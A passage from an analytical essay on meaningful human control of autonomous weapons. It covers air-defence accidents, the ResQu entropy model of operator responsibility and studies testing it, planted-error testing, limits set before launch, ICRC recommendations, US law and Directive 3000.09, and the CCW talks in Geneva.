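Three days later, on 25 December 2024, air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 as it tried to land at Grozny in southern Russia. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board (AFP via BSS, 2026). In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two missiles had exploded several metres from the aircraft, according to The Insider. He mentioned a Ukrainian drone in the area and a "technical malfunction" of the air defence system.

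Kazakhstan's investigators were more cautious in their interim findings. They presumed that parts of a warhead had caused the damage but could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Russia closed its criminal case in December 2025 without holding anyone accountable. The fullest explanation the two governments have agreed on is a phrase in Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), which attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system".

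That phrase could describe a system that fired by itself, a crew that launched by mistake, or a crew that meant to hit a drone and hit an airliner. Human control would have failed differently in each case, and the remedies would be, respectively, a change to the automatic mode, a safer firing procedure and a better way to identify aircraft. Bode and Watts suggest that officials find it more comfortable to blame people than machines. Iran blamed people in 2020, but Putin blamed the equipment, which also spared his government from explaining who had decided what. Kazakhstan's commission was still at work on 1 May 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). To establish which of the three happened, investigators would need the launcher's data and the crew's testimony, as Fogarty's team had from the Vincennes.

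## Measuring how much the human decides

Assessing how much operators influence a weapon in ordinary use requires a measure that covers engagements that went well, as well as the single disasters that accident investigators reconstruct. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes one and applies it to a simplified autonomous weapon. It uses "responsibility" to mean the operator's share in causing what the system does, which is different from legal blame.

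### Entropy and the human share

The model relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. An event that happens 5 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because anyone who always bets against it will usually be right. For outcomes with probabilities p, the formula is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Imagine an observer trying to predict whether the weapon will attack. At first the observer knows only how often it attacks, and the entropy of the action gives the total uncertainty. The observer then learns everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. The model attributes any remaining uncertainty to the operator:

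human share = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action carried out, and the vertical bar means "once the following are known". Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its estimate of how likely each possible situation is, and Yₛ is the action it selects. A score of 0 means these Y values completely determine the action, and 1 means knowing them doesn't help predict it. If the operator makes the final decision and the machine only outputs "attack" or "hold", the formula simplifies to H(X | Y) ÷ H(X), where X is the operator's choice and Y is the machine's output.

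Suppose the machine recommends attack in half of all cases. An operator who always agrees scores 0. Another operator accepts every "hold" but vetoes 5 per cent of the attack recommendations on independent grounds. The attack recommendations leave 0.286 bits of uncertainty each and the others leave none, so the average is 0.143. The weapon now attacks in 47.5 per cent of cases, which gives a total entropy of 0.998:

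0.143 ÷ 0.998 ≈ 0.14

| Attack recommendations vetoed | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 |
| 0.5 per cent | 0.02 |
| 1 per cent | 0.04 |
| 5 per cent | 0.14 |
| 10 per cent | 0.24 |
| 50 per cent | 0.62 |

The grounds have to be independent because the full formula includes the machine's own information. If the operator vetoed every attack to which the machine gave a low confidence figure, an observer could predict each veto from that figure, and the score would be 0.

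The ratio gives odd results at the extremes. An operator who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because the machine's output would still predict every action. If an operator refused every attack, there would be no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The model also assumes that no information is lost or garbled inside the system, so a launcher that sometimes ignored commands would make the human share look larger.

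### Why a coin toss scores as well as good judgement

An operator could veto attacks by tossing a weighted coin that comes up "veto" 5 per cent of the time. The human share would again be 0.14, because the observer can't predict the coin either. The table compares three operators who each receive 1,000 attack recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and veto about 50.

| Operator | Wrong attacks stopped, out of 50 | Right attacks stopped, out of 950 | Human share |
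|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Tosses the coin | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 0.14 |
| Vetoes only sound attacks | 0 | 50 | 0.14 |

The ratio measures influence, which is only part of meaningful control. An assessor also has to count how many wrong attacks and how many right ones the operator stopped. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, supports this approach by treating monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. An operator who vetoes at random stops about the same proportion of right and wrong attacks. A wider gap between the two proportions means the operator is better at telling right attacks from wrong ones.

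The human share can also understate how much the operator decides. If an operator and a machine both identify every target correctly from separate evidence, the machine's output predicts everything the operator does, so the operator scores 0 despite being able to make the same decisions without the machine. The ratio measures only what the human adds to the machine's contribution, so it can't distinguish an operator who independently confirms the machine's output from one who approves it without checking.

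### What the model predicts for weapons

Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They model targets and non-targets as two overlapping bell curves, and measure sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, as the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, shares its designers' priorities and sees different evidence than the machine does.

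Under these assumptions, the human share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor and 40 to 60 per cent when both are good, because a good machine gives the operator more reason to rely on it.

The human share of the decision can be larger when the operator's priorities differ from those built into the machine. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is below 10 per cent when both have similar evidence thresholds for attacking, but between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. An operator who puts far more weight on avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did has good reason to distrust the machine's recommendations, even if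 the machine is more sensitive.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model shows that a formal power to decide may have little effect, but a small average share doesn't make the operator dispensable. If a machine makes five errors in 1,000 attack recommendations, an operator who stops exactly those five has an average share of only 0.02 but prevents every wrong attack.

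The model can also give the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because it leaves out time and treats approving an attack and declining to stop it as the same choice. People don't seem to treat them the same way. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which people tended to contribute less when they supervised a machine that made the decisions than when the machine only advised them.

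### How people compared with the model

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could always be right, and the overlap was larger for half of the students. An automated aid showed its own classification as a red or green light. Every student judged 100 items with an accurate aid, which classified 87 per cent of items correctly, and 100 with a poor one, which classified 69 per cent correctly. The first 50 items with each aid were mainly for practice.

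In a second experiment, 30 students inspected the harder rectangles using two aids of equal sensitivity. One had an alarm threshold that suited the students' incentives. The other had a much lower threshold, so it caught 99.6 per cent of defects but also flagged 65 per cent of good items.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
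| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, but quick to raise an alarm | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, so the model is good at ranking situations, but its figures can be far off. When the machine was much better than the person, people had nearly four times the predicted influence. Douer and Meyer expect advanced weapons to have this kind of advantage over their operators.

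The extra influence made the results worse. In the first experiment, students with poor ability who used the accurate aid reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3. They would have done better if they had always followed the light. A regulator that only demanded a higher human share could therefore cause more mistakes.

These student inspectors trusted the machine too little, unlike the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who trusted it too much. The tasks were very different, since the inspectors had nothing else to do, saw the evidence for every item and learned immediately whether they were right. Operators on a long watch have none of these advantages, so the measured shares are a poor guide to how much a weapon's crew would intervene.

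The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Those with poor ability gave themselves 4.3 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the accurate one, while those with good ability gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. Across the six conditions, average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. However, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on what they had contributed. A correlation between averages also doesn't show that an individual operator can accurately report their own influence.

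Observers had more trouble judging responsibility. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the task with 30 pairs of students, in which one worked while the other sat behind and watched. All the working students had poor ability at the task. Their measured share of responsibility was 81 per cent with the poor aid and 49 per cent with the accurate one, against predictions of 69 and 12 per cent. The workers rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the accurate one, while the observers' ratings differed less, at 4.2 and 3.1. In an earlier study of a factory control room, managers had held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. A commander watching a crew may likewise overestimate how much the crew decides when the machine is very good.

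The experiment with pairs also measured how often workers overruled the aid's false alarms and its correct ones, which the human share leaves out. With the accurate aid, they overruled 38 per cent of false alarms and 15 per cent of correct ones. With the poor aid, they overruled 50 per cent and 29 per cent. The human share was therefore greater with the poor aid, where workers rejected more of the false alarms but also more of the correct ones.

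### What an assessor can learn from logs

An assessor can calculate the average human share from records of past decisions. The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, recommends logging every case in which a person overrides an AI decision. The guidance concerns personal data rather than weapons, and applying the model requires more detailed records. For each object, the log should contain the machine's measurements and recommendation, what the operator could see, what the operator decided and, if known, what the object turned out to be.

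The log must also include objects that the machine assessed but did not recommend attacking. If it contains only attack recommendations, the machine's output is always the same and can't help predict what the operator will do. An army that calculated the human share from such a log could truthfully report a perfect score of 1 for an operator who vetoes only one attack in 1,000.

Averages can mislead too, because the model assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time. Suppose a machine recommends attack in half of all cases, both on quiet days and during raids. The operator vetoes 10 per cent of these recommendations on quiet days and none during raids, and half of the recommendations come during raids. The human share is 0.14 when calculated from the combined log, but 0.24 for quiet days and 0 for raids when calculated separately. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and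 Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) extended the model to changing conditions and found that the human share is sensitive to changes in the operator's ability to detect targets, such as those caused by fatigue. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff". Assessors should therefore calculate separate scores for different workloads and hours of the shift.

This ratio cannot be calculated for a single strike, whatever the logs record, because entropy describes a pattern over many cases. Douer and Meyer (2023) offer two other measures for single events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One compares the operator's overall assessment with the assessments that would have followed from the machine's information alone and from the operator's own observations alone. It is 0 if the machine's information alone would have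 led to the same assessment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably score close to 0, since it had little information beyond the system's symbol and an unanswered IFF query.

The other measure rates how reasonable the action was, given what the operator knew:

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores 0.37. But the assessor has to choose the units, and if they count the same shortfall as ten units, the score drops to 0.00005. To use the measure, the assessor must state how much each outcome matters, but the measure can't settle a dispute between people who value those outcomes differently.

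### Planted errors as a test of control

A low veto rate alone doesn't show that an operator is passive, because the machine may rarely be wrong. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the British regulator similarly said that human reviewers' decisions may effectively count as solely automated if the reviewers routinely agree with the machine and also can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

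Signs that an operator was active are weak evidence of a genuine assessment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the subtle defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. So a record that a weapon's operator opened the video and felt sure of the target doesn't prove that the operator could have caught a mistake.

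Assessors can plant errors to test directly how much the human decides, because they know which recommendations are wrong. Suppose two operators each veto 10 of 1,000 attack recommendations. The assessor then gives each of them 60 false recommendations in a simulator and counts how many each one vetoes.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendations vetoed | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
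| Human share, if the machine recommends attack in half of cases | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Planted errors stopped | 54 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

Operator A is attentive and probably works with an accurate machine. Operator B would let most errors through, however accurate the machine has been so far. The assessor should mix sound recommendations with the planted errors, because an operator who expected a test and refused everything would stop all 60 errors.

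Small tests can make an operator look more reliable than they are. Someone who misses 14 per cent of errors still has about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping 20 out of 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an operator stops at least 95 per cent of such errors, the assessor would need to see them stop 59 in a row. If five in every 1,000 recommendations were wrong in ordinary use, it would take about 11,800 recommendations to produce 59 errors, and possibly nobody would ever learn which ones were wrong.

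Operators can learn to spot planted errors and still miss real ones, so the planted errors should resemble mistakes the machine actually makes, and recommendations should arrive as fast in the test as they would in combat.

If an operator misses many of them, the assessor can repeat similar cases with one thing changed. Allowing an extra minute shows whether the operator was short of time, and adding a second camera shows whether the operator was short of information. If neither change helps enough, or the weapon can't provide the extra time or information in combat, the veto won't reliably stop such errors, and commanders have to prevent them through the limits they set before launch.

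## Limits set before launch

Before launch, a commander can set a weapon's target profile, area, duration, number of attacks and conditions for stopping. For example, if scouts have seen a missile launcher in a valley, the commander could send a weapon that recognises only that type of launcher, confine it to ten square kilometres, and give it half an hour and a single warhead. The commander could also set it to shut down if it crosses the boundary or a sensor fails.

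People can set limits before launch, when they have time to study recent pictures, ask a lawyer and have a colleague check the plan. The limits keep working even when the operator is tired, overloaded or cut off from the weapon. A reviewer can also check whether a weapon stayed inside its area much more easily than whether its operator was thinking.

The limits depend on one another. A target profile may combine heat, weight, speed, radio emissions and shape, and programmers can add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals. But a weapon that moves around for hours will encounter more things its programmers did not expect. Boulanin and colleagues would therefore give a long-running weapon a narrower profile and a smaller area.

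### A planned strike, decision by decision

Armed forces already make most of their decisions about a planned air strike before take-off. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. The aircraft carries bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to preset coordinates.

| Stage | Who decides | The decision |
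|---|---|---|
| Approving the target | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander | Whether the compound is a lawful target worth attacking; they have not yet considered which weapon to use |
| Planning the attack | Planning staff | How much civilian harm to expect, how to reduce it, which bombs to use and where exactly to aim |
| Delegating authority | Commanders | Whether the pilot must ask again before striking; often not, if the expected civilian harm is low |
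| Briefing | Headquarters and the pilot's unit | What the pilot needs to know |
| Flight | The pilot | How to reach the zone from which the bombs can hit |
| Release | The pilot | Whether to press the switch when the computer suggests the moment |

Ekelhof, who interviewed or talked with more than 50 practitioners, thinks it is a mistake to judge the pilot alone. The pilot will probably never see the compound and doesn't gather intelligence about it or analyse the law, so the pilot's role in isolation looks uncomfortably like that of the person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on. Ekelhof asks instead whether the military organisation controls the critical decisions, and calls this kind of control "distributed control".

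Ekelhof's example is good evidence that people can have real control without making a last-second judgement. But the compound is one particular place that people studied and approved. For a weapon that searches for its target, the same staff would approve a description of the target, and their estimate of civilian harm would have to cover every place where something might match that description. The example also depends on having time. When a target appears unexpectedly, the pilot may receive too little information to know what kind of target it is.

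Sharing decisions among several people can also weaken control, because each person may assume that someone else has checked. The officer who ordered the Uruzgan strike was one of several people sharing decisions in this way, and he never received the evidence that the vehicles were harmless. Boulanin and colleagues accept that several people will share control of an autonomous weapon, but warn that dividing the roles badly could weaken that control.

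### Meaningful human command

Some writers want to turn this kind of planning into a formal act of command. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) examines how anyone can be responsible for machines that act too fast to follow, or so slowly that the supervisor's attention lapses. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that doctors might give them once they can no longer decide for themselves.

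An "advance control directive" would record a commander's instructions for a period when nobody can intervene. First the commander would work through possible situations in simulation, together with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They would slow down a system that reacts in milliseconds and speed up one that patrols the ocean for weeks, so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a document covering, among other things:

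- the machine's abilities and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it can handle;
- the missions it may carry out, and within what limits;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the legal rules that apply;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- safety procedures, and the records the machine must keep for later review.

Devitt holds that signing the directive makes a commander responsible only if the commander signed freely and knew the relevant facts, much as a patient's directive loses its force if doctors gave the patient misleading information. The chapter argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it should have a directive that sets out the justification and opens it to scrutiny. It does not recommend any particular weapon.

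Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that commanders can restrict it to functions they are able to plan for. This addresses unexpected behavior by the machine, but not by the enemy or civilians. The comparison also fails on consent, because a commander signs for other people's bodies rather than his own.

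Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" to mean a looser arrangement, in which the commander states a purpose and some bounds and the machine works out how to achieve it. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

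They present this as the initiative a good subordinate would show. For an ambulance it probably is, since waiting could kill the patient, but the same freedom would be dangerous in a weapon. If a weapon may search a larger area whenever it can't reach its commander, the commander has not limited the area, and any estimate of who might be in danger is wrong. Devitt's version is safer in this respect because the machine may take only the actions the commander has authorised.

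### The ICRC's limits and the reasons for them

The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that this person must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Nobody can do that unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The ICRC recommends two prohibitions and four restrictions.

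| Recommended limit | Reason |
|---|---|
| No weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | The user can't direct such a weapon at a specific military target, so using it amounts to firing blind |
| No weapons that target people | Whether a person is protected depends on context and can change in seconds; to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look like one about to shoot |
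| Only targets that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and radars | Their status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike, whereas a civilian lorry is a target only while it serves a military use |
| Limits on duration, area and scale of use | More changes can occur over a longer time and a larger area, and each additional strike needs its own justification |
| Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Civilian harm depends on who is near the target at the moment of the strike, which the user can't know in advance |
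| Effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off | Attackers have a duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful |

A weapon that doesn't allow intervention would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that switches the weapon off once it no longer serves its purpose.

Some of these ideas date back to at least 1907, when a treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each submunition seeks a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

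When the ICRC (2021) first made its recommendations, it argued that armed forces already observed similar limits. Most autonomous weapons then in use operated autonomously only for short periods, many were fixed in place, and apart from landmines the ICRC knew of none in use against people. The limits would therefore have little effect on a navy with a close-in gun but far more on an army that wants flying munitions to hunt for vehicles across open country, which is one direction in which the ICRC sees the technology moving.

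### How area and time change the risk

The ICRC warns that a weapon set to target utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much limits on area and time can help.

Suppose that in each square kilometre, two harmless lorries that could resemble the target appear every hour. A weapon that searches ten square kilometres for half an hour will meet ten of them on average. If each has a 1 per cent chance of matching the target profile by mistake, the chance of at least one false match is:

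1 − e^(−r × A × t × p) = 1 − e^(−2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095

Here r is the number of lorries per square kilometre per hour, A is the area, t is the time in hours and p is the chance of a false match per lorry. The result is about 9.5 per cent. Halving both the area and the time reduces it to about 2.5 per cent.

| Conditions | Harmless lorries met, on average | Chance of at least one false match |
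|---|---|---|
| 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes | 10 | 9.5% |
| Half the area | 5 | 4.9% |
| Half the area and half the time | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Original area and time, but a false-match chance of 0.1 per cent | 10 | 1.0% |
| Original area and time, but ten times the traffic | 100 | 63% |
| Twenty weapons, each searching its own area under the original conditions | 200 | 86% |

The ICRC also wants to limit scale, for the reason shown in the last row. A commander might accept the risk from one weapon, but when an army launches twenty or thirty, at least one mistake is nearly certain. A limit of one attack per weapon would hardly change the 9.5 per cent, but it would stop a weapon that had made one mistake from making another.

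The calculation assumes that lorries appear at random and at a steady rate, that the weapon examines each one once, and that it stays within its limits. It also assumes that nobody intervenes, that the weapon does not find its real target first and end the search, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If all the errors came from fog that occurs on one mission in a hundred and makes every lorry look like the target, the average number of false matches per mission would still be 0.1 and the chance of having any would fall to about 1 per cent, but on a foggy mission the weapon could match all ten lorries.

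Smaller limits can also mean that the weapon finds fewer real targets. If those targets are scattered as randomly as the lorries, searching half the area for half the time finds only a quarter as many. An army that flew four times as many missions to make up the difference would hit as many harmless lorries as before. Smaller limits therefore help only if the commander has good enough intelligence to put the smaller area where the targets are.

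### Ships, towns and changing scenes

Advance limits work best where people can watch an area, predict what will enter it and keep others out. At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone. A weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of one type of submarine is also unlikely to attack a merchant ship. Around a fixed site on land, soldiers can put up fences and warning signs. These measures can fail, for example if a fishing boat doesn't hear the announcement. Boulanin and colleagues stress that clearing an area doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to judge whether an attack is lawful.

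In a town, the limits would have to be so tight that the weapon would be of little use. If 200 similar lorries appeared per square kilometre per hour, a weapon could search one square kilometre for only three minutes before encountering ten. The calculation also leaves out people in nearby buildings, who could be killed even if the weapon hit the right target, and the wider effects of damaging a water or power supply.

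A limit that was sound at launch can become unsound within minutes. If a column of refugees turned into the valley and traffic rose from two to forty lorries per square kilometre per hour, the chance of a false match over the half hour would rise from 9.5 to 86 per cent, even with the weapon following every instruction. Stopping conditions help only with changes that somebody foresaw and that the weapon can detect, such as crossing a boundary or losing a sensor.

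People can also set the limits badly. The programmers who defined the Patriot's profile for anti-radiation missiles weren't facing an incoming threat, yet they made it so broad that a descending Tornado jet matched it. A bad target profile affects every engagement until someone corrects it, not just one as a bad decision at a console does.

Finally, the commander has to know how the weapon behaves. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases its framework on this knowledge, because people who understand the weapon and the situation can choose the right weapon and restrict the environment it operates in, which they must do before they can predict its effects. The commander must also know how darkness, weather and enemy tricks affect the sensors. Devitt gives the example of cardboard cut-outs of wheels that lead a sensor to identify a truck with 95 per cent confidence.

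To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon would mistake no more than 1 per cent of harmless lorries for targets, testers would have to present it with about 300 harmless lorries without a single mistake. The result would hold only for similar lorries in similar conditions. If the software keeps learning after launch, the result may no longer apply. Swarms are also hard to test, because their members may behave together in ways that none does alone. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a swarm.

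### Can an earlier decision replace a later one?

Bode and Watts would not accept even well-chosen limits as a substitute for judgement at the moment of use. For example, once refugees are in the valley, only someone watching it at the time could know that the previous day's estimate of the traffic no longer holds.

The main reply is that a fast engagement leaves no time for a later judgement. When a crew has three seconds to spare against an incoming missile, requiring a considered decision means either losing the ship or pretending that the crew made one. Strict limits set beforehand are then the only control people can really exercise, which is why Boulanin and colleagues would tighten them as the operator's role shrinks.

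This reply is convincing for a ship under attack, but not for every fast weapon. An attacker who chooses a weapon too fast to supervise has created the lack of time. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse anyone from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a slower weapon would have let a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it. The ICRC also holds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch.

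The two sides also mean different things by the moment of use. For Bode and Watts, it is when an operator faces one track on a screen. Boulanin and colleagues agree that earlier work, such as design and mission planning, cannot replace control at the moment of use, but for them that moment begins when someone activates the weapon. On their view, an officer who looks at the sea and the air traffic that day before switching on a gun is making a judgement about a specific attack.

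An officer can still exercise judgment after a ship's anti-missile gun is switched to automatic mode. The crew may not have time to assess an incoming missile, but they may have many minutes to notice that the ship is approaching a civilian air route and take the gun out of automatic mode. To use those minutes, the commander has to name the air route beforehand as a reason to stop and assign someone on board to watch for it.

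## Writing human control into rules and checking it

A 1987 American law requires an "affirmative human decision" before some missile defences open fire. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, it covers only command systems for strategic defences that strike a missile early in its flight, while the rocket is burning or soon afterwards. It does not cover Patriot, which intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. The Code lists several neighbouring provisions as repealed, but not this one.

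The undefined phrase has at least three readings. An officer could approve each interception, approve the defence against one raid, or put the system in automatic mode at the start of a crisis. All three are affirmative decisions by a human. Under the last reading, the officer decides before any missile is launched, and the system's use could comply with the law even if nobody assesses its targets.

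The choice matters for Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield with interceptors in orbit. These interceptors must reach a rising missile in the few minutes before the missile's motors burn out, so any time a person spends deciding leaves less time to get there. *The "Golden Dome"*, a paper from an American Physical Society meeting, calculates that a system allowing only 30 seconds to assess a launch would need 4,000 orbiting interceptors to stop one solid-fuelled intercontinental missile and 40,000 to stop ten. Allowing more time would require substantially more interceptors. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, says the command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

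General Michael Guetlein, who manages the programme, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. They want rules written in advance and rehearsed, as in Israel, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds with no human involved. But a false interception could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew, which is far more serious than sending people to a shelter unnecessarily.

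A newer section, in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551*, allows only federal officers, federal employees and members of the armed forces to decide to engage a missile. Taken literally, this would stop a computer from making the decision. But the section's title concerns privatised and subscription-based defences, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reads the section as a rebuff to companies that hoped to run such services. The section also has the same ambiguity as the 1987 law, because a lawyer defending an automatic system could argue that the officer who switched it on had made the decision.

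### The American directive and its reviews

Directive 3000.09's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is flexible. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that no single level suits every situation and that people can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sets sound limits and then lets the weapon operate without intervening could therefore comply.

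The Department of Defense directive is more concrete about equipment. It requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers can check all of these, but a console could meet every requirement and still give the operator no independent evidence about the target.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings are so substantially different that the original approval no longer covers it. The main exemption for autonomous weapons that can kill is for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target objects rather than people. The exemption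 relies on human supervision in the situations where a supervisor has the least time to intervene. The restriction to objects is a better justification for it, but it protects people only if the weapon can tell a missile from a crewed aircraft.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are because the public record doesn't show how often reviewers turn a weapon down. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the department about the reviews. Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

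Official descriptions of the policy can also be misleading. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule. It provides for weapons that attack without further operator intervention, so the statement is true only in the loose sense that a person activated the weapon.

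A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Gallego had asked what would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

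The Senate committee's draft defence bill would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. The Arms Control Association reports that controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and that the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply much of the evidence missing from the air defence record. However, it would give responsibility for checking the weapons to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

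Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. It argues on military rather than humanitarian grounds that armed forces need this minimum to stay effective, even though autonomy helps when communications fail or commanders have to act quickly.

The wording of definitions will affect which weapons are reviewed. A bill before the U.S. Congress defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The characterization agreed in Geneva depends on what a system can do. If a drone's software could choose targets but its maker did not intend anyone to use it that way, the drone could be semi-autonomous under the bill and autonomous under the Geneva text. Testers can examine what the software does much more easily than what its maker intended.

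### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The members of the CCW agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and first met on the subject in May 2014. In 2016 they decided to set up the expert group, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of these, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The group's 2023 report added practical measures, including training for operators and limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale. Governments then asked the group to draft the elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

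The drafts the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word most supporters of a treaty want, and leaves out "meaningful". The control required could sensibly differ between an empty ocean and a town. But unless the final text gives criteria, each government could decide for itself how much control each context requires.

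The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to start developing international rules, but it left open whether they will be legally binding. Experts have two years to draw up the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They must work by consensus, so a single government can block the result. For now, an operator's duties come from the existing law of war and from national rules such as the American directive.

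### What governments and campaigners want

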